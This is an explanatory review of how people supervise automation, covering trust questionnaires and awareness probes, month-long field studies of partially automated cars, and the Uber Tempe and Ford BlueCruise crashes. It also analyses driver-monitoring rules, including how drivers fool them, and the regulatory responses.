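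Heart rate, pupil size and the skin's electrical conductance change with arousal, and researchers can use sensors to record them continuously without asking the person anything. They usually compare the readings with a resting baseline or an easier version of the task. Such signals may show that someone is under strain or drowsy, but they are only loosely related to reliance. A driver's pulse can be calm whether they have checked the road and found nothing wrong or have stopped checking. Ranes and colleagues left physiological measures out of their study because they thought the suitable ones measured stress more than trust. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) reported no significant relationship between variation in heart rate and how much drivers said they trusted the car. One suggested explanation is that a demanding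 second task kept their heart rates much the same at every level of trust.

Awareness probes directly test what an operator knows about the situation. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed, the experimenter freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment and blanks the screens. The operator then answers questions about what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The score is the share of answers that match the state of the simulation, so operators can't raise it by overestimating their own awareness.

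SAGAT interrupts the task by freezing it, which can't be done in real traffic, and its questions can teach people what to look at before the next freeze. The answers also depend on memory, and an operator may not memorise an altitude that is always on display. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) used SAGAT with 24 Army aviators alongside eye tracking, heart and pupil measurements, and questionnaires. Displays that explained what the automation was doing and why changed how the aviators scanned the screen, but the aviators understood and predicted the situation better without the explanations. Eye tracking alone could easily have led a researcher to the wrong conclusion about their awareness.

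### Trust and complacency questionnaires

Questionnaires are the cheapest and most common way to measure trust. The best known is the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate their agreement with 12 statements, for example that the system is reliable, on a seven-point scale. Kohn and colleagues report that the checklist seems less sensitive than some other scales and biased towards positive answers. They also found that researchers very often write their own questions, which makes results hard to compare. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), a review of how researchers use a trust scale, warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undo its validity.

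A long questionnaire about trust at the end of an experiment depends on memory and misses changes along the way, but stopping people to ask more often disturbs the task. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, kept each interruption short by asking drivers in a simulator aloud how much they trusted the system at that moment. They asked this single question eight times in each drive of about 15 minutes. Repeating one question can track changes in trust, but it gives researchers fewer ways to check that the answers are consistent.

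Other questionnaires try to identify people who are prone to complacency. The original 1993 scale is mostly about attitudes to particular technologies, including cash machines and video recorders. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* criticises it for measuring trust more than willingness to monitor, and tests ten new statements on 475 people online. The answers formed two groups, one about using automation to lighten a workload and one about monitoring it. Only the monitoring group was significantly related to how often people said they would check a machine in imaginary situations, with an absolute correlation of 0.42. This moderate relationship is between two sets of statements by the same people, so it doesn't establish that those who score badly would miss a real failure.

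### Does trust predict intervention?

If people act on their trust, a short questionnaire could replace much of this equipment. The classic evidence that they do comes from simulated process plants, where operators could run parts of the process automatically or by hand. Muir and Moray found that operators used automation they trusted and took manual control when they didn't. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that didn't affect the plant's output. Operators also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

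Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, considered operators' confidence in their own manual control as well as their trust in the automation. In four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, operators' trust changed gradually over several trials after a fault, and they checked automation more often when they distrusted it. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. On this account, people intervene when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the automation, so two operators who trust it equally may behave differently.

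Later results are less consistent. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated Muir and Moray's procedure with undergraduates, who, unlike the original operators, used automatic control more than manual control. The undergraduates' trust depended most on how dependable the machine seemed, whereas the original study had found that trust began with faith. Wiczorek and Meyer found that students with more trust in their aid relied on it more, but that self-confidence made no difference.

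Patton collected correlations between people's stated trust in automation and how much they used or followed it. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, which means that trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in people's behaviour. In the published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) also found that improving a machine's reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. Imprecise measurement can explain only part of why the average correlation is so weak. If the trust and behaviour scores each had a reliability of 0.7, where 1 means no random error, the correlation without that error would still be only about 0.21.

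Muir and Moray's correlation of 0.71 comes from only six people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97, so the result is compatible with anything from a weak negative correlation to a nearly perfect positive one. The same table in Patton's review lists a correlation of −0.16 from their work.

An average of 0.15 doesn't necessarily contradict Lee's much stronger result, because the review compares trust and use across different people, while Lee's model follows the same operators over time. Suppose one operator usually rates their trust at 8 out of 10 and uses the automation 40% of the time, while another rates it at 4 and uses it 80% of the time. Comparing the two suggests that trust reduces use, yet each may use the automation more on days when their own trust rises. A change in someone's rating may therefore help predict how much they use the automation, even if the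 rating itself doesn't. But models like Lee's also use past behaviour to predict present behaviour, so part of the close fit may reflect operators leaving the controls as they were.

Trust seems to predict monitoring somewhat better. Patton found an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people watched the automation, but this comes from two studies with only 41 people in total. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* and found that people looked at the automated task less when they trusted the machine's performance more. They found no such relationship for trust in how the machine worked or in its purpose.

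Trust and monitoring can also change at different speeds. In a driving simulator, Ebinger and colleagues made the car swerve into the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. The 40 drivers' trust fell at once and took time to recover. Their monitoring rose as the failure began but dropped again as soon as it ended. Anyone inferring their monitoring from trust ratings taken shortly after a swerve would therefore have overestimated it.

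### The validity of planted failures

Failures planted in experiments are far more frequent than real ones. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes earlier trust experiments with one or two failures among 20 successes. Ebinger's drivers had two failures in a 15-minute drive, or eight an hour, while some real systems fail about once in 10 million hours. An experiment can show how people supervise a machine that fails often, but not how years of faultless operation would affect the same people.

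Participants also know that they are being recorded, and many will guess that an experiment on automation includes a failure. This probably makes them check more than they would at work, but a simulated crash injures nobody, which may make them check less. Ebinger and colleagues tried to create some risk by telling drivers that half of their payment depended on how they drove in heavy rain, although everyone received the full amount. The risk of losing money is still a weak substitute for the risk of a crash at 130 km/h. Because these influences work in opposite directions, researchers cannot correct a laboratory detection rate simply by adjusting it up or down.

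Comparisons between designs are less vulnerable, since the same artificial conditions apply to each, but they need many participants if each person meets only one failure and so contributes a single yes or no. Suppose people notice 50% of failures with one design and 70% with another, which would be a large improvement in a cockpit or a car. An experiment with 20 people per design has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. An 80% chance requires about 93 people per design.

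Researchers can solve this by testing more people once each, but not by giving each person more failures, because only the first failure comes as a surprise. Comparing two designs then takes nearly 200 participants, which is feasible with students but much harder with airline pilots or reactor crews.

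## How drivers' attention changes with weeks of partial automation

A laboratory session is too short to show how someone supervises automation after a month without trouble. Researchers therefore lend people cars fitted with cameras and later review the video, noting when the drivers hold a phone, eat or let go of the wheel. These studies capture ordinary driving, but the drivers choose when to switch the automation on. The automation also seldom fails during recording, so the video shows what drivers do with their eyes and hands but not whether they would have caught a mistake.

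### A month in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lend cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque, which had only adaptive cruise control. The other ten drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steers but requires the driver to keep hold of the wheel.

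IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that the Evoque drivers were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with cruise control on than off, and that the difference grew with familiarity. They did not text more. The Volvo drivers changed most when the car was also steering. IIHS later found errors in the coding of the Volvo video and redid it. It also dropped the Evoque results because nobody had checked them the same way. By the corrected figures, signs of disengagement were over three times as likely after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and hands-free driving was 17 times as likely.

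*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same ten drivers again, together with 19 others. Its odds ratio of about 17 for hands-free driving compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks. Between the first two weeks of Pilot Assist and the last two, the odds of driving hands-free rose nearly tenfold. The ten drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of their time on Pilot Assist in the first half of the month and 6.2% in the second. But they used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in total in the second half, so 6.2% is less than four minutes of driving.

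The larger study covers about 139 hours on motorways and similar roads around Boston between 2016 and 2019. Volvo updated the software twice during that time. The first update kept the automatic steering active on stretches where it had previously cut out, and the second made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. Reagan and colleagues therefore analysed the drivers in three groups. They measured the share of time spent on "visual-manual" activities, such as handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating and grooming.

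| Drivers | Share of time on such activities when driving by hand, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Share with Pilot Assist on | Total hours with Pilot Assist on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 before either update | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| 10 after the first update | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| 9 after both updates | 15.2%, then 18.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

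For two weeks, the 20 earlier drivers spent less of their time on non-driving tasks with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand, and then the pattern reversed. This is thin evidence that complacency grew with trust. Among those who drove after the first update, the whole increase came from eating, grooming and similar tasks, while their use of phones and screens with Pilot Assist on fell from 6.7% of the time to 1.3%. The 24.7% recorded for this group amounts to about nine minutes, which a few long meals could account for.

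Drivers also used the automation less as the month went on. Reagan and colleagues suspect that some drivers tried it cautiously and then stopped using it, which would make the change in behaviour look larger than it was. Suppose a careful driver is distracted 5% of the time and a relaxed one 25%, and each uses the system for an hour. The average is 15%. If the careful driver then stops using the system, the average rises to 25% even though neither driver's behaviour while using it has changed.

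The behaviour of the nine drivers who joined after both updates is harder to explain this way. They used Pilot Assist far more than the earlier drivers, and from the start they were doing something else for about a third of the time it was on. The researchers had also begun recruiting people by how many motorway miles they drove, and these drivers' training had stressed the system's benefits, whereas the earlier drivers had heard more about its limits. Reagan and colleagues could not separate these influences from the effect of the new software.

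When these nine drivers drove by hand, their odds of doing something else at the same time rose by about half between the first and second halves of the month, while their odds with Pilot Assist on hardly changed. By the end, the difference between manual and assisted driving was no longer statistically significant. Something other than the automation was making them more relaxed in the borrowed car.

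### Learning when the warnings come

Drivers can also learn how a car's attention warnings work. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 first-time users of partial automation for a month as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Tesla's Level 2 system, Autopilot, monitored attention by checking whether the driver was applying a slight turning force to the wheel. If not, it showed a message and a flashing blue light, then gave louder and more urgent warnings. As a last resort, it slowed the car down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

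The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that initial warnings per 1,000 miles rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, while the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, most often by nudging the wheel, and they became quicker with practice.

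The video suggests that drivers did not become more attentive, even though the number of escalations fell. As the weeks passed, they spent more time looking away from the road and doing other things from ten seconds before each warning to ten seconds after it. They also took their hands off the wheel again sooner once the warning stopped. They had learned how long they could leave the wheel alone and what they had to do to stop a warning.

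Still, the number of warnings is a poor measure of inattention. In about half of them, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the sensor to detect. Mueller and colleagues examined behaviour only around the warnings, so they could not tell how attentive the same people were during the rest of the trip. They also had no comparison with manual driving, which triggers no such warnings. Drivers also differed greatly, with one accounting for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

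Drivers who own their cars may do more to avoid the warnings than volunteers who have borrowed one. Reagan and colleagues cite interviews in which some Tesla owners described defeating the sensors to prevent the warnings altogether.

### Days without automation

None of these comparisons accounts for drivers choosing when to use automation. If drivers switch it off and put their phones away in heavy traffic or snow, they will use their phones more with automation on even if the automation has no effect on their phone use.

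Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, avoided this problem in a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity supported by American motoring clubs. Thirty people commuted for six to eight weeks in one of five Level 2 cars, made by Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan. The researchers encouraged them to use the automation as often as they felt comfortable, except on one randomly chosen day each week, when they had to leave it off. For each week, the researchers coded the video from that day and from one other day with similar weather. The coders covered the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on, so that their expectations could not influence what they recorded.

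Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, with no significant change over the weeks. They used it less when traffic, weather or roadworks made driving harder, so their manual driving on an ordinary day was not a fair sample of their driving overall.

The results depended heavily on which manual driving was used for comparison. With automation on, drivers texted more and did more secondary tasks overall than when they had chosen to drive by hand. Compared with the days when they had to leave it off, the only significant increase was in listening to the radio. Drivers also showed more visible signs of fatigue with automation on than when they had chosen manual driving, but not significantly more than on the days without it. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, conclude that people turned the automation on when undemanding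 driving already put them at risk of fatigue.

Drivers handled their phones more with each week in the car, but the increase was similar whether the automation was on, off by choice or off by instruction. (The published results include one p-value of 0.03 for a difference in trend in the total of all secondary tasks, but this is probably a misprint, because the accompanying F statistic of 1.18 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.3.) Strayer and colleagues suggest that drivers were growing comfortable doing other things in these particular cars, regardless of the automation. The nine Volvo drivers who became more distracted when driving by hand fit that explanation.

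This casts serious doubt on the simple explanation that drivers learn to trust the automation and therefore pick up the phone, but does not rule it out. The drivers who drove by hand one day a week had automation on the other days, and a habit of checking messages that began with the automation on could have carried over. Ruling that out would take another group of drivers who never had automation. A difference that is not statistically significant may also be real, and a moderate one would be easy to miss with 30 drivers. On the other hand, the days without automation included the difficult stretches on which drivers would normally have switched it off and concentrated. Including those stretches should have made automation look worse by comparison, but it still did not look much worse.

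Other parts of the same project suggest that drivers did change how they supervised the car. Warnings for failing to hold the wheel or watch the road became more frequent over the weeks, and some drivers treated them as a nuisance and silenced them by pressing gently on the wheel. In surveys, participants said they were increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander.

Before and after the weeks of commuting, the participants also drove with a researcher beside them while performing a detection task. Slower responses to a simple signal in this task suggest that driving is taking up more attention. In the first session, they seemed to pay more attention to the road with automation on than off. By the second session, attention under automation had fallen, but only on the easier of two stretches of motorway, and recordings of brain activity showed no decline. New users may find automation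 demanding to supervise, so part of the fall could be due to participants becoming less tense as they got used to it.

### Instruction and experience

If attention slips because people do not understand the system's limits, explaining those limits should help. In a Japanese driving simulator, 55 people with no hands-on experience of Level 2 automation received one of three briefings, each about five minutes long. One gave minimal information, another explained how the system sensed the road and controlled the car, and the third focused on the conditions in which it might fail. Participants then supervised 15 minutes of automated motorway driving. At the end, the car in front braked too hard for the system to handle, and the system alerted them to take over.

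Average trust rose from about 54 to 68 out of 100, and the type of briefing made no significant difference to the rise. The short practice drive before the main one seems to have raised trust more than the five-minute briefing did. Trust averaged about 58 after the briefing and 69 after the practice, and it was no higher after the main drive and its emergency. People who were told about the system's limits did not report less mind-wandering than the others. People who were told how it worked took over faster than those told about its limits, with a median of 2.1 seconds against 2.8, but not significantly faster than those given the minimal briefing. A single session is too short to show what instruction or experience would do over several weeks.

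Drivers seem to learn more from experiencing the system's limits than from a description of them. In Munich, 45 people drove a simulated city commute five times over roughly ten days, in a partially automated car that warned them if they looked away for too long. The car handled everything for 22 of them. The other 23 faced five situations per drive that the car could not handle, each with four seconds' notice to take over.

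Near the end of the last drive, the car's automation failed without warning in both groups. The car did not slow down for a 10 km/h sign and continued towards a barrier around roadworks, which was nearly six seconds past the sign at the 30 km/h speed limit.

| Response to the silent failure | Car had handled everything (22 drivers) | Car had often asked for help (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after passing the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
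| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers whose car had often prompted them to intervene reacted significantly earlier. They also trusted it less and looked more at its status display. There were so few close calls that the difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the experimenters tested the two versions months apart with different volunteers instead of assigning people at random. But the result agrees with the laboratory finding that people monitor a machine more closely when its reliability varies than when it is constant. This is a problem for manufacturers, because improving a system until it rarely needs intervention will remove the experience that kept these drivers alert.

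In both groups, drivers had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time, and this share did not change significantly over the five drives. The warnings may have limited it, but they did not prevent the collisions.

### A paid observer in Tempe

Commuters are in the car for other reasons and may regard supervising the automation as a chore, but supervision is a test operator's whole job. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test vehicles, a converted Volvo, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

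The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The operator was looking down towards a mobile phone for most of the last few seconds, looked up about a second before the collision and braked only after it. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because of distraction by the phone throughout the trip.

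Uber was partly blamed for overseeing its operators poorly and for lacking adequate measures against complacency. Some months earlier, the company had gone from two people per car to one. Cameras recorded the operators at work, but managers rarely looked at the footage, so operators would usually have received the same pay, and no comment, whether they watched the road or a phone. The operator had also driven this route many times before with the software in control.

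The crash shows that people don't always keep watching just because it is their job. The operator was trained, paid and explicitly required to supervise an experimental vehicle, yet was no better prepared to intervene than the driver in San Antonio. The crash does not establish when the operator's attention began to slip or how many of Uber's other operators behaved the same way.

### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

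More distraction does not necessarily mean more crashes, because a car that holds its lane and its distance may protect a driver who glances at a phone. Reagan and colleagues think the outcome depends largely on whether that protection outweighs the extra inattention. The nine Volvo drivers in the last group spent about 17% of the time on visual-manual activities when driving by hand and 32% when using Pilot Assist. If such activities doubled the risk of a crash, a figure chosen only for illustration, the extra distraction would raise the overall risk by about 13%, and Pilot Assist would have to prevent 11% of crashes to offset that. If they multiplied the risk by five, Pilot Assist would have to prevent 26%.

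The field studies cover too few miles to show which is nearer the truth. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. At that rate, one would expect about 0.04 crashes in the roughly 20,000 miles that the Volvo and Tesla studies of 2024 analysed together.

Insurance records cover far more driving, and they provide little evidence that partial automation improves safety. In 2020, IIHS reported that adaptive cruise control might have some safety benefit beyond that of collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, but that neither field tests nor insurance claims showed a similar benefit from adding lane centring. IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reached much the same conclusion in 2024 from analyses of Nissan and BMW cars. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, has repeatedly reduced crashes. Cars with partial automation usually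 have emergency braking as well, so researchers who compare them with older cars can easily attribute its benefits to lane centring.

An insurer generally knows what equipment a car has but not whether the driver was using it. If a system is on for a tenth of all miles and prevents a fifth of the crashes that would have happened in those miles, total crashes fall by only about 2%, assuming that the risk per mile is otherwise the same with the system on or off. That would be hard to distinguish from the effect of who buys the car, because people who pay extra for automation may be older or richer than other drivers, or may drive more on motorways.

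Manufacturers know when their systems are on. Tesla reported one crash for every 7.6 million miles with Autopilot engaged in early 2024, and one for roughly every million miles without it. But people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Suppose there is one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads, whether or not the automation is on. If 90% of automated miles and 40% of manual miles are on motorways, there are 1.2 crashes per million automated miles and 2.2 per million manual miles. The automated rate is 45% lower even though the automation prevents no crashes. When the transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type, the apparent reduction in crashes fell from 43% to 10%.

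Even on one motorway, drivers may switch the system off before a difficult junction, as the AAA commuters tended to do when conditions got worse, and a crash there then counts against manual driving. A crash can also be wrongly attributed to manual driving if the driver takes over a second before an impact that the automation had made unavoidable, which is why Tesla counts crashes within five seconds of Autopilot disengaging as Autopilot crashes. Fatal crashes that investigators select because automation was on are no better a guide to its safety, since they leave out the crashes it prevented.

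The surest remedy would be to randomize when the automation is available, as Strayer and colleagues did for one day a week. A trial would need about 1,500 crashes in the manual condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in crashes. At one crash per half a million miles, that means about 750 million miles with the automation unavailable and as many with it available, or more if all the driving is on motorways. Realistically, only a manufacturer able to switch the feature on and off remotely across a large fleet could run such a trial.

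## Driver monitoring and shared steering

Drivers who borrowed a Tesla for a month soon learned how little they had to do to silence its steering-wheel warnings. Many carmakers now point a camera at the driver's face instead. A camera gives more direct evidence of attention, but engineers still have to choose what counts as attentive. Other designs leave some of the steering to the driver, in the hope that this will keep them watching the road.

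### From a glance to a warning

The steering-wheel sensor, the older kind of monitor, does not detect where the driver is looking. In 2016, a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, when his car hit a lorry with Autopilot on. According to the NTSB, Autopilot had been engaged for 37 minutes of the trip, and the sensor had registered his hands for a total of 25 seconds.

The Ford Mustang Mach-E that crashed in San Antonio in 2024 had a camera on top of the steering column. With BlueCruise on, the monitoring worked like this:

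1. The camera tracks the direction of the driver's eyes and head.
2. Software assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the centre screen, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
3. A timer runs while the gaze is anywhere else. After five seconds, the driver gets a visual warning, along with a chime unless they are looking at the instruments, where the warning appears.
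4. A driver who keeps looking at the instruments gets the chime three seconds later. If the driver still does not look up, the sound becomes continuous and the car adds a warning that the driver can feel.
5. If nothing works, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot see the lane lines.

A look at the windscreen lasting just 0.2 seconds sets the timer back to zero.

This system detects only distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford's separate drowsiness feature detects irregular steering, so it is of no use while the car is steering itself.

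Suppose a driver looks away for just under five seconds, glances ahead for 0.2 seconds, and keeps repeating this. The share of time spent looking away is

5 ÷ (5 + 0.2) ≈ 96%

The driver sees the road for just over two seconds in every minute and never gets a warning. At 74.7 mph, the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, the car travels about 167 metres during each look away and 7 metres during each glance ahead. At 80 mph, the highest speed at which BlueCruise works hands-free, it travels about 179 metres during each look away.

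People can spot a road hazard in a very short glance, but mostly when they expect one. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which half of the road scenes contained a hazard. Younger people needed about a quarter of a second of video to judge 80% of the scenes correctly, and older people needed nearly half a second. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, which is still more often than drivers meet a stopped car on a quiet motorway, and people who saw brief clips missed 57% of the hazards.

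The length of the look away matters too. Horrey and Wickens (2007) had people drive a simulator by hand and occasionally made a hazard appear just after they looked back at the road, leaving about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. After looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took two seconds on average to respond and had more collisions. After looking away for less than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds on average and had no collisions. A monitoring rule that resets with every forward glance does not account for this effect.

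### Eight seconds before San Antonio

In the five seconds before the Ford hit the Honda, the Ford's driver looked at the centre screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. The three glances at the road total one second. One passage of the NTSB's report puts their total at no more than 0.4 seconds, but that must be the length of the longest single glance. The system's confidence that he was attentive ranged from medium to high.

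None of his looks at the screen was long by the standard of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which advises designers of in-car screens to keep each look away from the road to two seconds or less. The danger came from the sequence of glances, which Ford's timer could not detect because it kept restarting.

The system had warned him earlier, though, with a visual warning and a chime 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it, each time because he had been looking away for at least five seconds. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds. When the second warning came, the Ford was roughly 270 metres from the Honda. A car at that speed can stop on a dry road in about 120 metres, including 1.5 seconds for the driver to react.

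The warning came early enough to prevent the crash, but it only required the driver to look at the windscreen for a fifth of a second. Nobody knows where he looked during the three seconds after the warning, because the detailed record starts later. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all", and later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

Investigators see only the cases in which monitoring failed, so this crash doesn't show how often the same chime makes a driver look up in time. The criticism of the 0.2-second reset doesn't depend on that frequency, because the flaw is evident from the rule itself.

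### A phone held in front of the road

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another 2022 Mach-E with hands-free BlueCruise on hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius in the left lane to help its driver, and the crash killed both men.

The monitoring system recorded the Ford driver as looking at the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before impact and rated her attentive with high confidence. But an image the same camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held there. The system classified his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time, because the camera faces the driver and does not capture what is between the wheel and the glass.

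Distraction was only part of the cause. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but they would not show use of other apps.

The Ford was also travelling at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Because the road curved, the Elantra was visible for about five seconds at that speed, compared with nearly eight at the limit. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them for part of that time. The Ford's sensors registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, and never with enough confidence to trigger braking.

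Ford's cars have a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. They could also set the feature to allow 20 mph over the limit, so even with it on, the car could have entered the roadworks at 65 mph. Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither driver had done so.

The NTSB recommended that driver monitoring in Ford's new cars count short looks away that add up over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and time warnings to minimize how long drivers look away. It also wants BlueCruise to work only when emergency braking is on and to limit speeding more tightly. It asked NHTSA to require all new cars with partial automation to have similar monitoring, record what the automation was doing, and notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford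 learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International for driver monitoring standards. NHTSA is still doing research, and SAE International never replied. In a statement to the car-buying site CarPro, Ford said that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents", and that it would seriously consider the recommendations. The statement does not distinguish between the two crashes, and in San Antonio the person who had been drinking was in the stopped Honda. CBT News reports that NHTSA had three investigations into BlueCruise pending when the NTSB released its findings.

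Both crashed cars had BlueCruise 1.0, and the latest version is 1.4. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's customers have now driven a billion miles hands-free. Ford reported three fatal crashes involving its partial automation between July 2021 and December 2025, but these figures don't give a reliable crash rate because the company finds out about some crashes by chance.

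### Stricter rules

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, already accounts for repeated short glances. Under its protocol, as the NTSB describes it, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a stretch, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30. Only a forward look of two seconds resets the count. The system must also detect a phone held at the top of the wheel.

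Here is how the two rules would treat a driver who keeps repeating the same pattern of glances:

| Pattern of glances | Time looking away | First warning under Ford's rule | First warning under Euro NCAP's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 5 seconds away, 0.2 ahead | 96% | Never | After 3 seconds |
| The last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash | 80% | Never | After about 12 seconds |
| 1 second away, 1 ahead | 50% | Never | After about 19 seconds |
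| 2.5 seconds away, 2.5 ahead | 50% | Never | Never |

The last two drivers look away equally often, but only one gets a warning, because the other looks forward for 2.5 seconds, which is long enough to reset the count. Resetting the count makes sense if people need a couple of seconds to work out what is happening on the road.

Drivers could still game the stricter rule. A driver could look away for nearly ten seconds in total, broken up by three very brief glances at the road, then look ahead for two seconds and start again. Their eyes would be off the road almost 80% of the time, but they would have to take one proper look at it about every 13 seconds, which Ford's rule doesn't require.

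UN Regulation 171, which governs the approval of partial automation in Europe, requires cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. When the driver looks away, the car must ask them to look back after at most five seconds, then give stronger warnings and eventually make a controlled stop if they don't respond. A car that fails these requirements can't be sold with the feature, whereas a poor Euro NCAP rating only makes a car less attractive to buyers. A separate EU law has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, including when people drive manually.

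IIHS rates the full set of safeguards around partial automation. It wants two kinds of alert within 20 seconds of a driver looking away or letting go of the wheel, and a third kind or an emergency slowdown by 30 seconds. Its testers also try to fool the system, such as by hanging a weight on the wheel. In the first IIHS ratings, published in March 2024, 11 of the 14 systems got the lowest grade. BlueCruise was one of them, although the NTSB notes that BlueCruise compared favourably with other manufacturers' systems.

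Stricter monitoring also produces more warnings, including some for drivers who are only checking a blind spot. People may comply less with alarms that are often unnecessary.

A driver can also see a hazard and not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, a study the NTSB cites, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path, and 21 of the drivers hit the object even though they were looking at it. They had expected the car to deal with it. An eye-tracking camera would have rated these drivers attentive.

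### Tesla and its sleeping drivers

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, controls speed, changes lanes and obeys traffic lights. It is still a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that NBC News found 43 videos that seem to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a congressman from Illinois, asked the government whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera covered or the driver wearing sunglasses. Tesla and NHTSA did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

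The 43 videos of sleeping Tesla drivers are evidence that the monitoring can fail at its easiest task, since a sleeping driver looks away for much longer than five seconds. They can't show how common this is, because people post the most striking footage, some of it may be staged, and millions of Teslas are on the road. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes owners using sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves to deceive the camera. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a prompt encouraging drowsy drivers to "stay focused with FSD". A tired driver might reasonably take that as advice to let the system do more of the driving, but the system depends on an alert person to supervise it.

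NHTSA is conducting two investigations of FSD. It opened one in October 2025, covering 2.9 million cars, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. In March 2026, it escalated the other, which covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether FSD detects when visibility is too poor for the system and warns the driver. Both are mainly about what the car does, but the second is directly relevant to supervision because, without a warning, drivers have to notice the problem themselves.

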